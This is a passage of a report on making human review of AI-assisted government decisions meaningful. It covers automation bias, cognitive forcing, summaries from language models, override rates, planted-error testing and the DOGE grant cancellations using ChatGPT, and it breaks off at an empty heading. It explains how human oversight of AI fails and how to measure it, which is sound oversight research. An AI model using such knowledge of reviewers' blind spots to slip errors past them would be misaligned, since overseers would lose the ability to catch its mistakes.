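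The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued its final guidance in July. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists four areas to examine: people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and monitoring of override rates. The March consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), contains detailed questions that a manager can put to staff.

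### Working conditions

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category but rarely did. The EDPS reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One adviser, quoted in the Dutch draft, recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

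An adviser who accepted a wrong category had nothing to explain. Recording only departures therefore slightly penalises disagreement, as did the extra sentences HUD staff had to write to keep a regulation. An agency can remove this penalty by asking for a reason of the same length whether the adviser agrees or disagrees, although this takes time on every file. The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends stating the power to override in the task description, and letting staff halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

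The Dutch authority would not punish an official for a mistake made when departing from the advice, but it would still have the agency check the quality of officials' work. A supervisor can do both by assessing what the official read and how they reasoned, rather than whether the outcome matched the recommendation.

Giving officials the authority to disagree does not determine how they use it. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first, even when nobody had stated them. A planning officer whose department has a housing target might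 similarly overrule advice to protect habitat more readily than advice to build. If managers want the officer to weigh housing and habitat as the statute requires, they should keep the target out of the officer's appraisal.

The time an official needs depends on the question. A person can confirm almost at once that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. An official who is short of time will usually find it quicker to agree, because disagreeing requires finding a reason in the file. The Dutch authority sets no standard time, but suggests going through the process several times with the people who do the work, using invented cases if necessary, to see how long a decision takes. The EDPS proposes setting a maximum workload for each shift and keeping reviewers free of other tasks.

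A competent official understands both the subject and the system. The Dutch authority asks whether officials could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether they know how its output would change if an input changed. Where nobody knows both well enough, it suggests that subject experts work alongside colleagues who understand the software. The EDPS recommends showing trainees cases in which the system failed, because research has found that seeing failures directly can reduce automation bias. Professional experience is not enough to prevent this bias. In a study of 27 radiologists, both novices and veterans became significantly less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

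Decisions without a correct answer need a different kind of training. The EDPS advises giving staff criteria for judging whether such a decision is a good one. For wetland permits, trainees could read past decisions in which competent engineers weighed similar facts differently, along with the engineers' reasons. This would teach them that a recommendation is one defensible answer among several.

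An official who has only the data the algorithm used can do little more than repeat its work. The Dutch authority gives the examples of a payment that looks fraudulently large because someone misplaced a comma, and an address field left blank because the person has a protected address. To catch either mistake, the official must be able to open the original record, contact the person if necessary and correct the data. The authority also warns that a request for more information can burden the person who receives it, so officials need to know when a question is worth asking.

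A record of reasons lets other people check that all this happened. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, has reported the authority's concern that human intervention after its software selected a case was not always meaningful, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it was. Without records, an agency is no better able than an outsider to tell which of these problems it has. Respondents to the Dutch consultation, summarised in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), suggested giving officials a way to record disagreement with the algorithm. This would also help officials who reach the recommended outcome for different reasons, because their agreement would otherwise look like an endorsement of how the system weighed the considerations.

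Respondents also warned that an agency may blame individual reviewers for errors caused by its own broader choices. Good working conditions for reviewers cannot make up for a bad system. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly should not be used until it is fixed.

### When to show the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a person's first, quick response so that they think before accepting an answer. Doctors, for example, sometimes have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to practices of this kind in medicine and aviation. In software, the interruption usually comes before the AI's advice appears.

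*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one forcing version, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another they had to click a button to see it, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds.

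| Right ingredient identified | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, although people without AI still did much better. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, participants answered correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. With forcing, some participants probably rejected good advice. Agencies can therefore expect forcing to help most where the system's errors are common or especially harmful.

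Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chooses its software by staff satisfaction may choose badly. The improvements also went mostly to people who enjoy demanding mental work. A 30-second wait on each of 90 files would take 45 minutes of an official's day.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a first view over a delay. A first view does leave a record, however, which is an advantage for value judgements. If a district engineer notes that the homes seem worth the loss of habitat, reads the recommendation and then refuses the permit, the engineer and any later reviewer can see that the engineer's view changed and ask why. But the engineer must read the file before forming that view, which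 takes far more than 30 seconds in a busy office.

Meal planning is very different from public administration, and results on a more serious task were less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Agencies should test a forcing design on their own staff before relying on it.

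### What the advice contains

Officials often ask for explanations, and regulators recommend them. Across five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people weigh effort against benefit, and check the advice if the explanation makes checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation that only makes the advice easier to believe can do harm. In an experiment reported by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

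An explanation is useful if the official can see from it where to look. An official can check "The income on page 14 is above the limit" in a few seconds. A paragraph on why protecting a habitat outweighs building homes may be just as clear, but the official can judge it only by weighing the two again.

This is an argument for giving reasons on both sides of a contested decision. Officials who read the best cases for and against the permit still have to choose between them, but they don't have to come up with the opposing case themselves, as they would if they read only one. None of the experiments above compared these two formats, so an agency that adopts the two-sided format should treat it as a promising guess. It doubles the reading, and a model may write one side better than the other.

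Offering several options is a similar idea, and the meal experiment shows a weakness in it. The simulated AI always listed four replacements. When it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, all four were replacements for the wrong ingredient, and most people made a mistake. Three layouts for a housing scheme would have the same defect if they all depended on a mistaken flood map, or if none left the marsh alone. The official needs to know what the options have in common and to be able to add another.

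Both regulators favour stating how reliable an output is, for example with a confidence score. In one version of the meal experiment, participants who saw a percentage whenever the AI was unsure of its suggestion did no better than those who saw only the explanation. For a forecast, a range may be more useful than a percentage, since an official can ask whether the decision would change at either end. For a value judgement, "80% confident that the habitat matters more" has no clear meaning, so it would be better to state the criteria behind the recommendation and whether a modest change in them would reverse it.

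The last choice is how to design the screen. Respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted agencies to avoid designs that encourage people simply to accept the output. The EDPS warns that even colours can have this effect, and the Dutch authority objects to red risk scores in fraud detection because they suggest guilt. A preselected "accept" button encourages acceptance even more strongly. The closest test in the meal experiment was a version that showed no suggestion until the participant asked for one. It did about as well as the other forcing designs, but the experiment did not test a preselected answer. Leaving both buttons unselected adds only one click per file, so an agency hardly needs experimental evidence to justify it.

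### Summaries and drafts from language models

A well-written summary can easily seem like the whole file, whereas a score of 17 obviously isn't. Respondents to the Dutch consultation mentioned people's tendency to treat what they see as all there is. A summary encourages this because its prose shows no gap where something has been left out.

The British Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the summaries took 23 minutes less to review a transcript than a comparison group, or 32% less time. A similar proportion of decisions in both groups passed a quality check. These results are encouraging, especially for applicants who have waited a long time.

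But technical specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot tested how caseworkers performed with filtered summaries. Without the filter, an official with 90 files would receive about eight defective summaries, all unmarked. Even after filtering, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The caseworkers also reported their own times, and the pilots were small.

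The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to search for each passage they wanted to check. A second tool, which searches the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries, supplied references and required caseworkers to open the full note, and it saved 37 minutes per case. This shows that a tool can send officials to the source and still save time, but because the tasks differ, it does not prove that references add no time.

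None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. They may be right, and several described the summaries as a refresher on a case. But people in the sentencing experiments did not notice that a risk score had changed the weight they gave to risk, so interviews are a poor way to detect this kind of influence. One objection, made in a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, is that both tools create new text for the caseworker instead of indexing the existing evidence. Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, answered a parliamentary question about monitoring the summaries by saying that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). His answer leaves the decision with caseworkers but does not address whether they read the summary before the evidence.

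Some remedies are simple. The software can mark the transcript pages that the summary didn't draw on, so the official knows where an omission might be. It can list contradictions in the evidence separately instead of merging them into a single account. In a contested case, the official can read the transcript first and then use the summary to check their memory, though this saves less time.

Drafts raise a similar problem, because a finished paragraph hides the assumptions behind it. In research on data analysis cited in *AI Watchdog*, people became better at checking and steering an AI's work when the system broke it into steps and assumptions that they could edit. A planning officer could ask for a list of these before asking for a draft. If the list includes "assumes the culvert is as wide as on the plans", the officer can strike it out, whereas they may never notice the same assumption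 in a fluent draft.

Models also differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, both 4%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

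A model can have a low rate and still know little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest, giving 10 wrong answers. Another answers 30 correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest, giving seven wrong answers and leaving 63 questions open. The second model would frustrate an official who wants help, but when it declines to answer, the official learns that it doesn't know. The first model's ten errors look just like its 80 correct answers. The test also measures what models remember, not how faithfully they summarise a document they are given. Before choosing a model, an agency should therefore test it with questions about real files, including some that the files cannot answer.

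### Ninety files in 450 minutes

Most of these measures take time, and an agency can calculate whether its officials have enough. Suppose an official works 450 minutes a day, after breaks and meetings, and receives 90 files, which allows five minutes for each. If reading the evidence takes 20 minutes, the official can read at most 22 files. If weighing the interests and writing reasons takes another ten minutes per file, the number falls to 15. Training and screen design won't change this, although a summary might. With the 32% saving from the Home Office pilot, reading would take about 14 minutes and the official could read 33 files, still well short of 90.

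Many officials would cope by glancing at every file for a minute and reading the ones that look difficult. The glances take 90 minutes, which leaves 360 for reading, enough for 18 files. The official signs the other 72 relying on the recommendation. Under the EDPS's presumption, the agency should treat these decisions as automated, but the applicants will probably never learn that.

The agency has three more honest choices, which it can also combine.

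| Choice | Arithmetic for one day | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 90 files × 20 minutes = 1,800 minutes, or four officials | Taxpayers, or the services that lose the money |
| Fewer files | 22 files read and 68 left over | Applicants who wait, unless fewer cases need a decision |
| Open automation of simple files | 18 files × 20 minutes = 360 minutes, leaving 90 for appeals | People with a wrong decision who do not appeal |

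Hiring more officials is often the hardest option to fund. Four officials would have time only to read the files, and the agency would need six if each file took 30 minutes. Serious decisions may need even more staff, because the EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. If two officials each spent 20 minutes reading every file, the agency could complete the equivalent of 11 files a day per official.

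To reduce the number of files without creating a backlog, the agency or the legislature has to reduce the number of cases that need an individual decision, as the Corps did when it set conditions in advance for nationwide permits. At 68 files a day, a backlog would pass 1,300 in four working weeks, and a late decision can do as much harm as a wrong one. Setting conditions in advance moves the value judgement from the official to whoever writes the conditions, which may be an improvement if they do it in public.

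Automating the 72 simple files still leaves the official 18 to read, but it frees the 90 minutes that would have gone on glancing at every file. That is enough time for about four appeals a day at 20 minutes each, and every applicant whose file is automated knows that a computer decided it and how to object. If ten people a day appeal, the agency will need more staff, so it should estimate the number beforehand. It can automate only files that a rule or a checkable fact settles, and only where the law allows, even if that is fewer than the 72 it needs to take off the official's workload. If only 40 of the 90 files qualify, the other 50 need 1,000 minutes of reading, which is more than two officials can do in a day.

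## Testing whether human review improves decisions

The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Good working conditions, such as enough officials and 20 minutes per file, make that effect possible, but the agency has to measure it to know whether the officials make any difference.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist covering, for example, whether reviewers have had training and whether the system has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which they observe reviewers at work and count how many bad outputs they catch. The checklist is cheap, but an agency could tick every item while its officials approved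 every output. Experiments need skilled staff, and their results may not carry over to another office. The paper suggests adding an experiment where the checklist gives unclear results. For a system that affects thousands of people, it is safer to plan the experiment from the start, because a checklist does not measure how many mistakes reviewers miss.

### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials depart from, is usually the easiest figure to obtain. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and officials override 50. The override rate is 5% in both columns below.

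| Result | Well-aimed overrides | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations left in place | 60 | 95 |
| Total errors after review | 70 | 140 |

A tenth of the recommendations are wrong, so 50 random overrides would correct about five errors and introduce about 45, raising the total from 100 to about 140. Review reduces errors only if more than 25 of the 50 overrides correct wrong recommendations.

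This calculation assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and that overriding a right one creates an error. Both are true if there are only two possible outcomes, such as paying or refusing a fixed grant. But an official who rejects a wrong benefit amount may replace it with another wrong amount. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-aid payments, allows for this. Reviewing only flagged cases met the study's target in 17 jurisdictions if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, and in 21 if they corrected all of them. In the example above, officials who corrected only 32 of the 40 wrong recommendations they overrode would leave 78 errors instead of 70.

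An override rate of zero is easier to interpret than one slightly above zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, treats an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as not reviewing at all. When the rate is slightly above zero, it would help an agency to compare it with how often its senior officials depart from their human advisers' recommendations.

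Human review can also make a good system's decisions less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives a hypothetical example of a medical system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors substituted their own answer whenever they disagreed, errors would double from 100 to 200 per 1,000 patients. Less accurate reviewers can still help, but only if they can tell when not to override the system.

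### A trial with three comparisons

The most direct test compares officials alone, the system alone, and officials with the system. Suppose officials alone make 150 errors per 1,000 files, the system alone makes 100, and officials with the system make 80. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this synergy, because the combination does better than either alone. Synergy is the most demanding of the paper's three forms of effective oversight, and the other two are detecting the system's errors and taking over when it fails.

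If officials using the system make 120 errors, they make fewer than they would alone but more than the system would alone. Where the law requires an official to decide, the agency should probably keep this arrangement, because the lawful alternative is for officials to decide alone, which produces 150 errors. Where the law allows automation, the agency has a reason to consider it. If officials using the system made 170 errors, they would decide better without it.

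The agency runs the trial by randomly choosing the files on which officials see the advice, as in the Wisconsin bail trial. It can score the system's recommendations afterwards, so the design works even where only a person may decide. Ben-Michael and colleagues add that the people affected should not learn whether the official saw the advice, because knowing might change their behaviour and distort the result.

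Someone also needs to establish the right answers without seeing the AI's advice. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and comments. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, which may have moved those scores closer to the AI's. The experts also got to reconsider each score, which might have helped even without the AI. A benefits agency could avoid both problems by assigning files at random and having experienced staff fully investigate a sample without seeing the recommendation.

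A trial needs about 1,350 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7%. A small planning department may not decide that many contested applications in a decade, so it would have to run the trial jointly with other departments or use a test that needs fewer cases.

### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, the agency deliberately makes some recommendations wrong and counts how many the officials catch. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passenger bags. A screener who raises the alarm learns at once whether the item was a projection and, if it was, checks the bag again without it.

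In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more projected items also caught more of the real items that undercover testers tried to smuggle through, which is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill. However, screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the smuggled items, perhaps because some projections look artificial. An agency's own test will therefore probably overstate somewhat how well its reviewers catch real errors.

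Suppose officials catch 24 of 60 planted errors, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), about 0.063. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 52%. The agency can conclude that officials miss many errors, but it can't tell whether they catch a third or a half. Testing 240 errors would halve the margin. The uncertainty is greater if a few officials handled most of the files, because the results are not independent.

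Measuring one person takes longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a usable first indication, provided the items were hard enough. They recommend a higher standard for results that have consequences for an individual, which took an average of 214 projections to reach. An official who reads 22 files a day, of which 3% contain a planted error, would need about 150 working days to see 100 such errors. Most agencies should use the test to judge the whole arrangement, not to rank their staff.

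People are worse at finding rare things, so a training exercise with errors in a third of the files will overstate how many errors officials catch in ordinary work. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones and include both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A single total could hide an important difference between the two, since officials who caught 20 of 30 wrongful approvals but only four of 30 wrongful refusals would also score 24 out of 60.

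That pattern is quite plausible. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment process in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Only the successful candidate's application receives meaningful human judgement.

A planted error must never reach the public. The software can replace it with the correct version as soon as the official responds, or the agency can use closed files. Managers should tell staff that the tests take place, as airports do, but not which files contain planted errors.

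### Spotting errors and being willing to object

To tell whether review improves decisions, an agency needs to count how often officials reject sound advice as well as how often they catch the system's errors. Suppose the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and officials catch 40 of those errors. If they also wrongly override more than 40 of the 900 correct recommendations, or about 4.4%, they add more errors than they remove.

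Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell errors from sound outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

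| Result per 1,000 files, 100 of them with wrong advice | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 (40%) | 70 (70%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 45 (5%) | 180 (20%) |
| Errors after review | 105 | 210 |
| Sensitivity | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Criterion | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that officials override, and F the share of right recommendations that they override. Sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F), and the criterion, which measures response bias, is −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]. Z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means that officials need less evidence to override a recommendation.

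Team B catches far more errors than Team A because it objects more often, but it is no better at recognising them. Telling Team A to be more sceptical would probably give it Team B's results, with 30 fewer missed errors and 135 more new ones. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error were more than 4.5 times as bad as a new one. Better evidence or training might raise sensitivity and reduce both kinds of mistake.

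Advice can change how much evidence people require without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI, and so made a different mix of mistakes. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation required about as much evidence as those without AI. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but did not stop recommendations from changing how much evidence they required.

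Investigating benefit fraud is very different from solving word puzzles, but an agency could easily miss a similar change. If its investigators began to find fraud on weaker evidence while missing fewer real cases, their accuracy might stay the same even though more innocent claimants would lose their benefits.

### Second decisions, time and appeals

Agencies can collect three further kinds of evidence once a system is in use. One is a blind second decision, in which another official decides a random sample of files from the original records, without seeing the advice or the first decision. Suppose the two officials agree on 70% of the files. To interpret this, the agency needs to know how often two officials agree when neither has seen advice. If that figure is 71%, the advice has probably changed little. If it is 85%, the advice is probably changing decisions, but someone must still investigate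 the disagreements to find out which decisions were right. Deciding 200 files a second time, at 20 minutes each, takes about 67 hours.

A version that takes less work is to have officials note a provisional view before they see the recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the official's view differs from the recommendation. Officials may write vague notes if they know someone will compare the two, so the agency should still commission some second decisions.

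Short review times can show that officials did not read the files properly. For example, if a file takes at least 20 minutes to read and the median review lasts two, at least half of the files were not read in full. Long review times do not prove that officials read the files, because the software may just be slow. Real effort does not guarantee a better answer either. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation, but the two groups' accuracy was not significantly different.

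Appeals bring in facts that officials may have missed, but the people who appeal are an unusual group. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 20 win. The successful appeals amount to 2% of refusals and 40% of appeals, but neither figure shows how many of the other 950 refusals were wrong. If staff re-examined 100 of those at random and found eight mistakes, the agency could estimate that about 76 of the 950 were wrong, though with a wide margin of error. Applicants also have no reason to appeal against a wrongful approval, so the agency has to sample approvals as well.

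### Why a review fails

These tests can show that review is failing without showing why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold. The test results would differ depending on which condition was missing.

| Condition | Meaning | Possible sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
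| Causal power | The official can change the outcome | Managers or other software reverse the overrides |
| Epistemic access | The official knows enough to recognise a risk and avert it | Officials catch planted errors only when testers hand them the original records |
| Self-control | The official can stay attentive and carry out a decision | The catch rate falls sharply towards the end of a shift |
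| Fitting intentions | The official wants to do the job properly, with due regard for everyone affected | Officials catch errors that cost the agency money but pass those that cost applicants money |

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. It would therefore be unfair to blame an official for approving a bad refusal if the official could not open the records. The Dutch data protection authority similarly writes that responsibility "should not lie with the assessor alone", in a consultation document quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

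The four conditions come from an argument about what effective oversight means, not from experiments. They are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, since this varies by job. An agency can use them to explain a poor catch rate, but they don't replace measuring the rate. They are also based on the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, which only partly describes the job of a district engineer weighing homes against habitat.

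### Decisions without a right answer

All the error counts so far require somebody to know the right answer. The agency may have no such answer when officials weigh one public interest against another.

An agency can sometimes create a partial standard for testing human review. Langer, Baum and Schlicker's approach also covers unfair outputs, but only after somebody has chosen a standard of unfairness. Whoever has authority over wetland permits could similarly declare that any recommendation that ignores flood risk to neighbours is defective. Testers could then plant such recommendations and see which reviewers object. This works only for clear failures. Dong and colleagues planted errors in ratings that were partly a matter of opinion, and had to discard eight of the 34 because the experts had no clear consensus or could not have checked the answer from the video. Most disputes about homes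 and habitat would have to be excluded for the same reasons.

For the remaining cases, the agency has four substitutes, none of which measures whether the decision was right.

Auditors can check whether the written reasons address the interests that the law names. For wetland permits, they would compare a sample of decisions with the regulation's list of factors and the main objections in each file to find any factor that officials routinely leave out. They could not tell whether the stated reasons were the official's actual reasons, and a language model can easily write a paragraph on each factor. For a stricter test, auditors can ask whether the reasons would fit another application equally well. If they would, the official has probably not weighed this application.

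The agency can also test whether officials weigh the interests differently without the advice. Suppose it gives officials the same invented applications, randomly varies only the recommendation, and finds that they grant 65% when the system recommends granting and 35% when it recommends refusing. With 200 decisions in each group, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points, so the recommendation clearly influences them. That influence may be useful if the advice drew attention to something they had missed. A third group could therefore receive the same facts and arguments with no recommendation. If that group grants about half of the applications, the recommendation itself is probably influencing the others. Asking all three groups to estimate the flood risk would also help show whether the advice changed their forecasts or the weight they gave each interest.

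A third approach is to check whether the spread of decisions narrows after launch. If ten officials used to grant between 40% and 80% of similar applications and now grant between 58% and 64%, applicants depend less on which official handles their file. But the officials may have replaced their own weighting of the factors with the system's. This is the more likely explanation if decisions move towards the system's recommendations and away from the old average. New guidance or a change in the applications could have the same effect, so the agency should compare an office that has not yet adopted the system. It also needs enough files, because with 50 each, two equally strict officials who grant 60% on average could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance.

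Finally, an outside panel can read the reasons and say whether it accepts them, even where its members would have decided differently. The panel should include people who tend to favour building and people who tend to favour conservation, and should not know which decisions involved AI. It should also review some decisions from before the launch, for comparison, and a few with an obvious gap in the reasons, to check that it is reading carefully. Its approval would be evidence that people with different priorities can accept the reasoning. But panels may prefer fluent prose, and whoever selects the members influences the verdict.

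The four measures are more useful together. If officials' decisions vary less and move closer to the system's recommendations, officials decide differently without seeing them, and the reasons they give are similar across files, then they are probably relying on the system to weigh competing considerations. An agency would then have good grounds to act, even if nobody had shown that any permit decision was wrong.

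### Acting on the results

An agency should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any results, because a team that has spent two years on a system will usually find a reason to continue. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that, without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, particularly if auditors accept justifications written afterwards.

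| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Errors cluster in one type of case | Correct the system, or stop giving advice on those cases |
| The recommendation changes how officials weigh interests but adds no facts | Replace it with options and their consequences |
| Officials with enough time and information miss planted errors | Retrain them, then test again with new errors |
| Officials decide worse with the system than without it | Withdraw it |
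| Review adds nothing, and the law allows automation | Admit that the process is automated and provide the safeguards |
| Review adds nothing, and the law requires an official to decide | Change the conditions of review and test again, or withdraw the system |

Retraining officials is the cheapest response, but it makes sense only if they could have caught the errors with the time and records they had. If a second test shows no improvement, the agency should look for another cause rather than retrain them again. Walter (2023) argues in *Human Oversight Done Right* that the law should rely on people to monitor AI only where they do it effectively.

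The fifth row fits guidance from the ICO, which expects human involvement to be consistently meaningful if an organisation relies on it to avoid the Article 22C safeguards. However, if a district engineer's review adds nothing, telling applicants that the model decided does not make the automated decision lawful.

A rule for withdrawing the system needs a threshold and a sample size. Suppose the agency will suspend the system if the whole 95% interval for the catch rate lies below 50%. If reviewers catch 24 of 60 planted errors, the system stays in use because the interval reaches 52%. If they catch 96 of 240, the rate is still 40%, but the interval runs from about 34% to 46%, so the agency suspends the system. The agency should also fix the dates on which it checks the results. If it checks ten times as results accumulate and acts the first time they appear significant, a test designed to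 give a false alarm 5% of the time will give one nearly 20% of the time. It should act on evidence of serious harm without waiting for the next scheduled check.

Officials who work on single files usually cannot apply these rules. A planning officer can reject one recommendation but cannot stop a model that misjudges every site on a flood plain. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of individual outputs from oversight of the whole system, and give the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects one report while a clinical lead suspends the tool for the conditions it gets wrong. An agency needs someone who can likewise suspend a system for the types of case it gets wrong, and who did not commission it. That person will also have to plan for the backlog after a suspension, because officials will decide fewer files when they go back to reading every one themselves.

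## Cases in which officials stopped deciding

Courts and inquiries have documented three failures in unusual detail: the cancellation of American humanities grants in 2025, Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The technology ranged from a chatbot to a calculation that anyone could do on paper. In each case, the people the law made responsible for a decision left it to someone or something else. Dutch officials opened individual files and still did enormous harm, so adding a person to the process does not always solve the problem.

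### Humanities grants in the United States

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, teaching and public programmes in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Its chair makes the grants, but must normally hear from a council of 26 private citizens with knowledge of the field before approving or rejecting an application. Outside specialists and the agency's staff assess each proposal first. A senior official who had worked there for about twenty years could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and in the examples he recalled, the recipients had broken the terms.

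The fullest account of what happened in 2025 comes from McMahon (2026), the judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (NEH). In January of that year President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021 high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. Both were members of DOGE, the team that also planned to delete federal regulations with an automated tool. They were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and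 "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had rated not applicable and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, which nobody with authority over the programme had approved.

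ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of surviving Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a whaling exhibition whose description included the word "inclusive". It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature. Fox and Cavanaugh read only the descriptions in the spreadsheet, though a quick look at the applications might have cleared up some of the odder results.

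Fox copied the replies into the lists of grants to cancel, alongside the staff ratings. The government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. McMahon counts 1,057 that DOGE cancelled solely because of a DEI label. The rest had no such label, and DOGE cancelled them because the previous administration had awarded them.

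### Who decided about the grants

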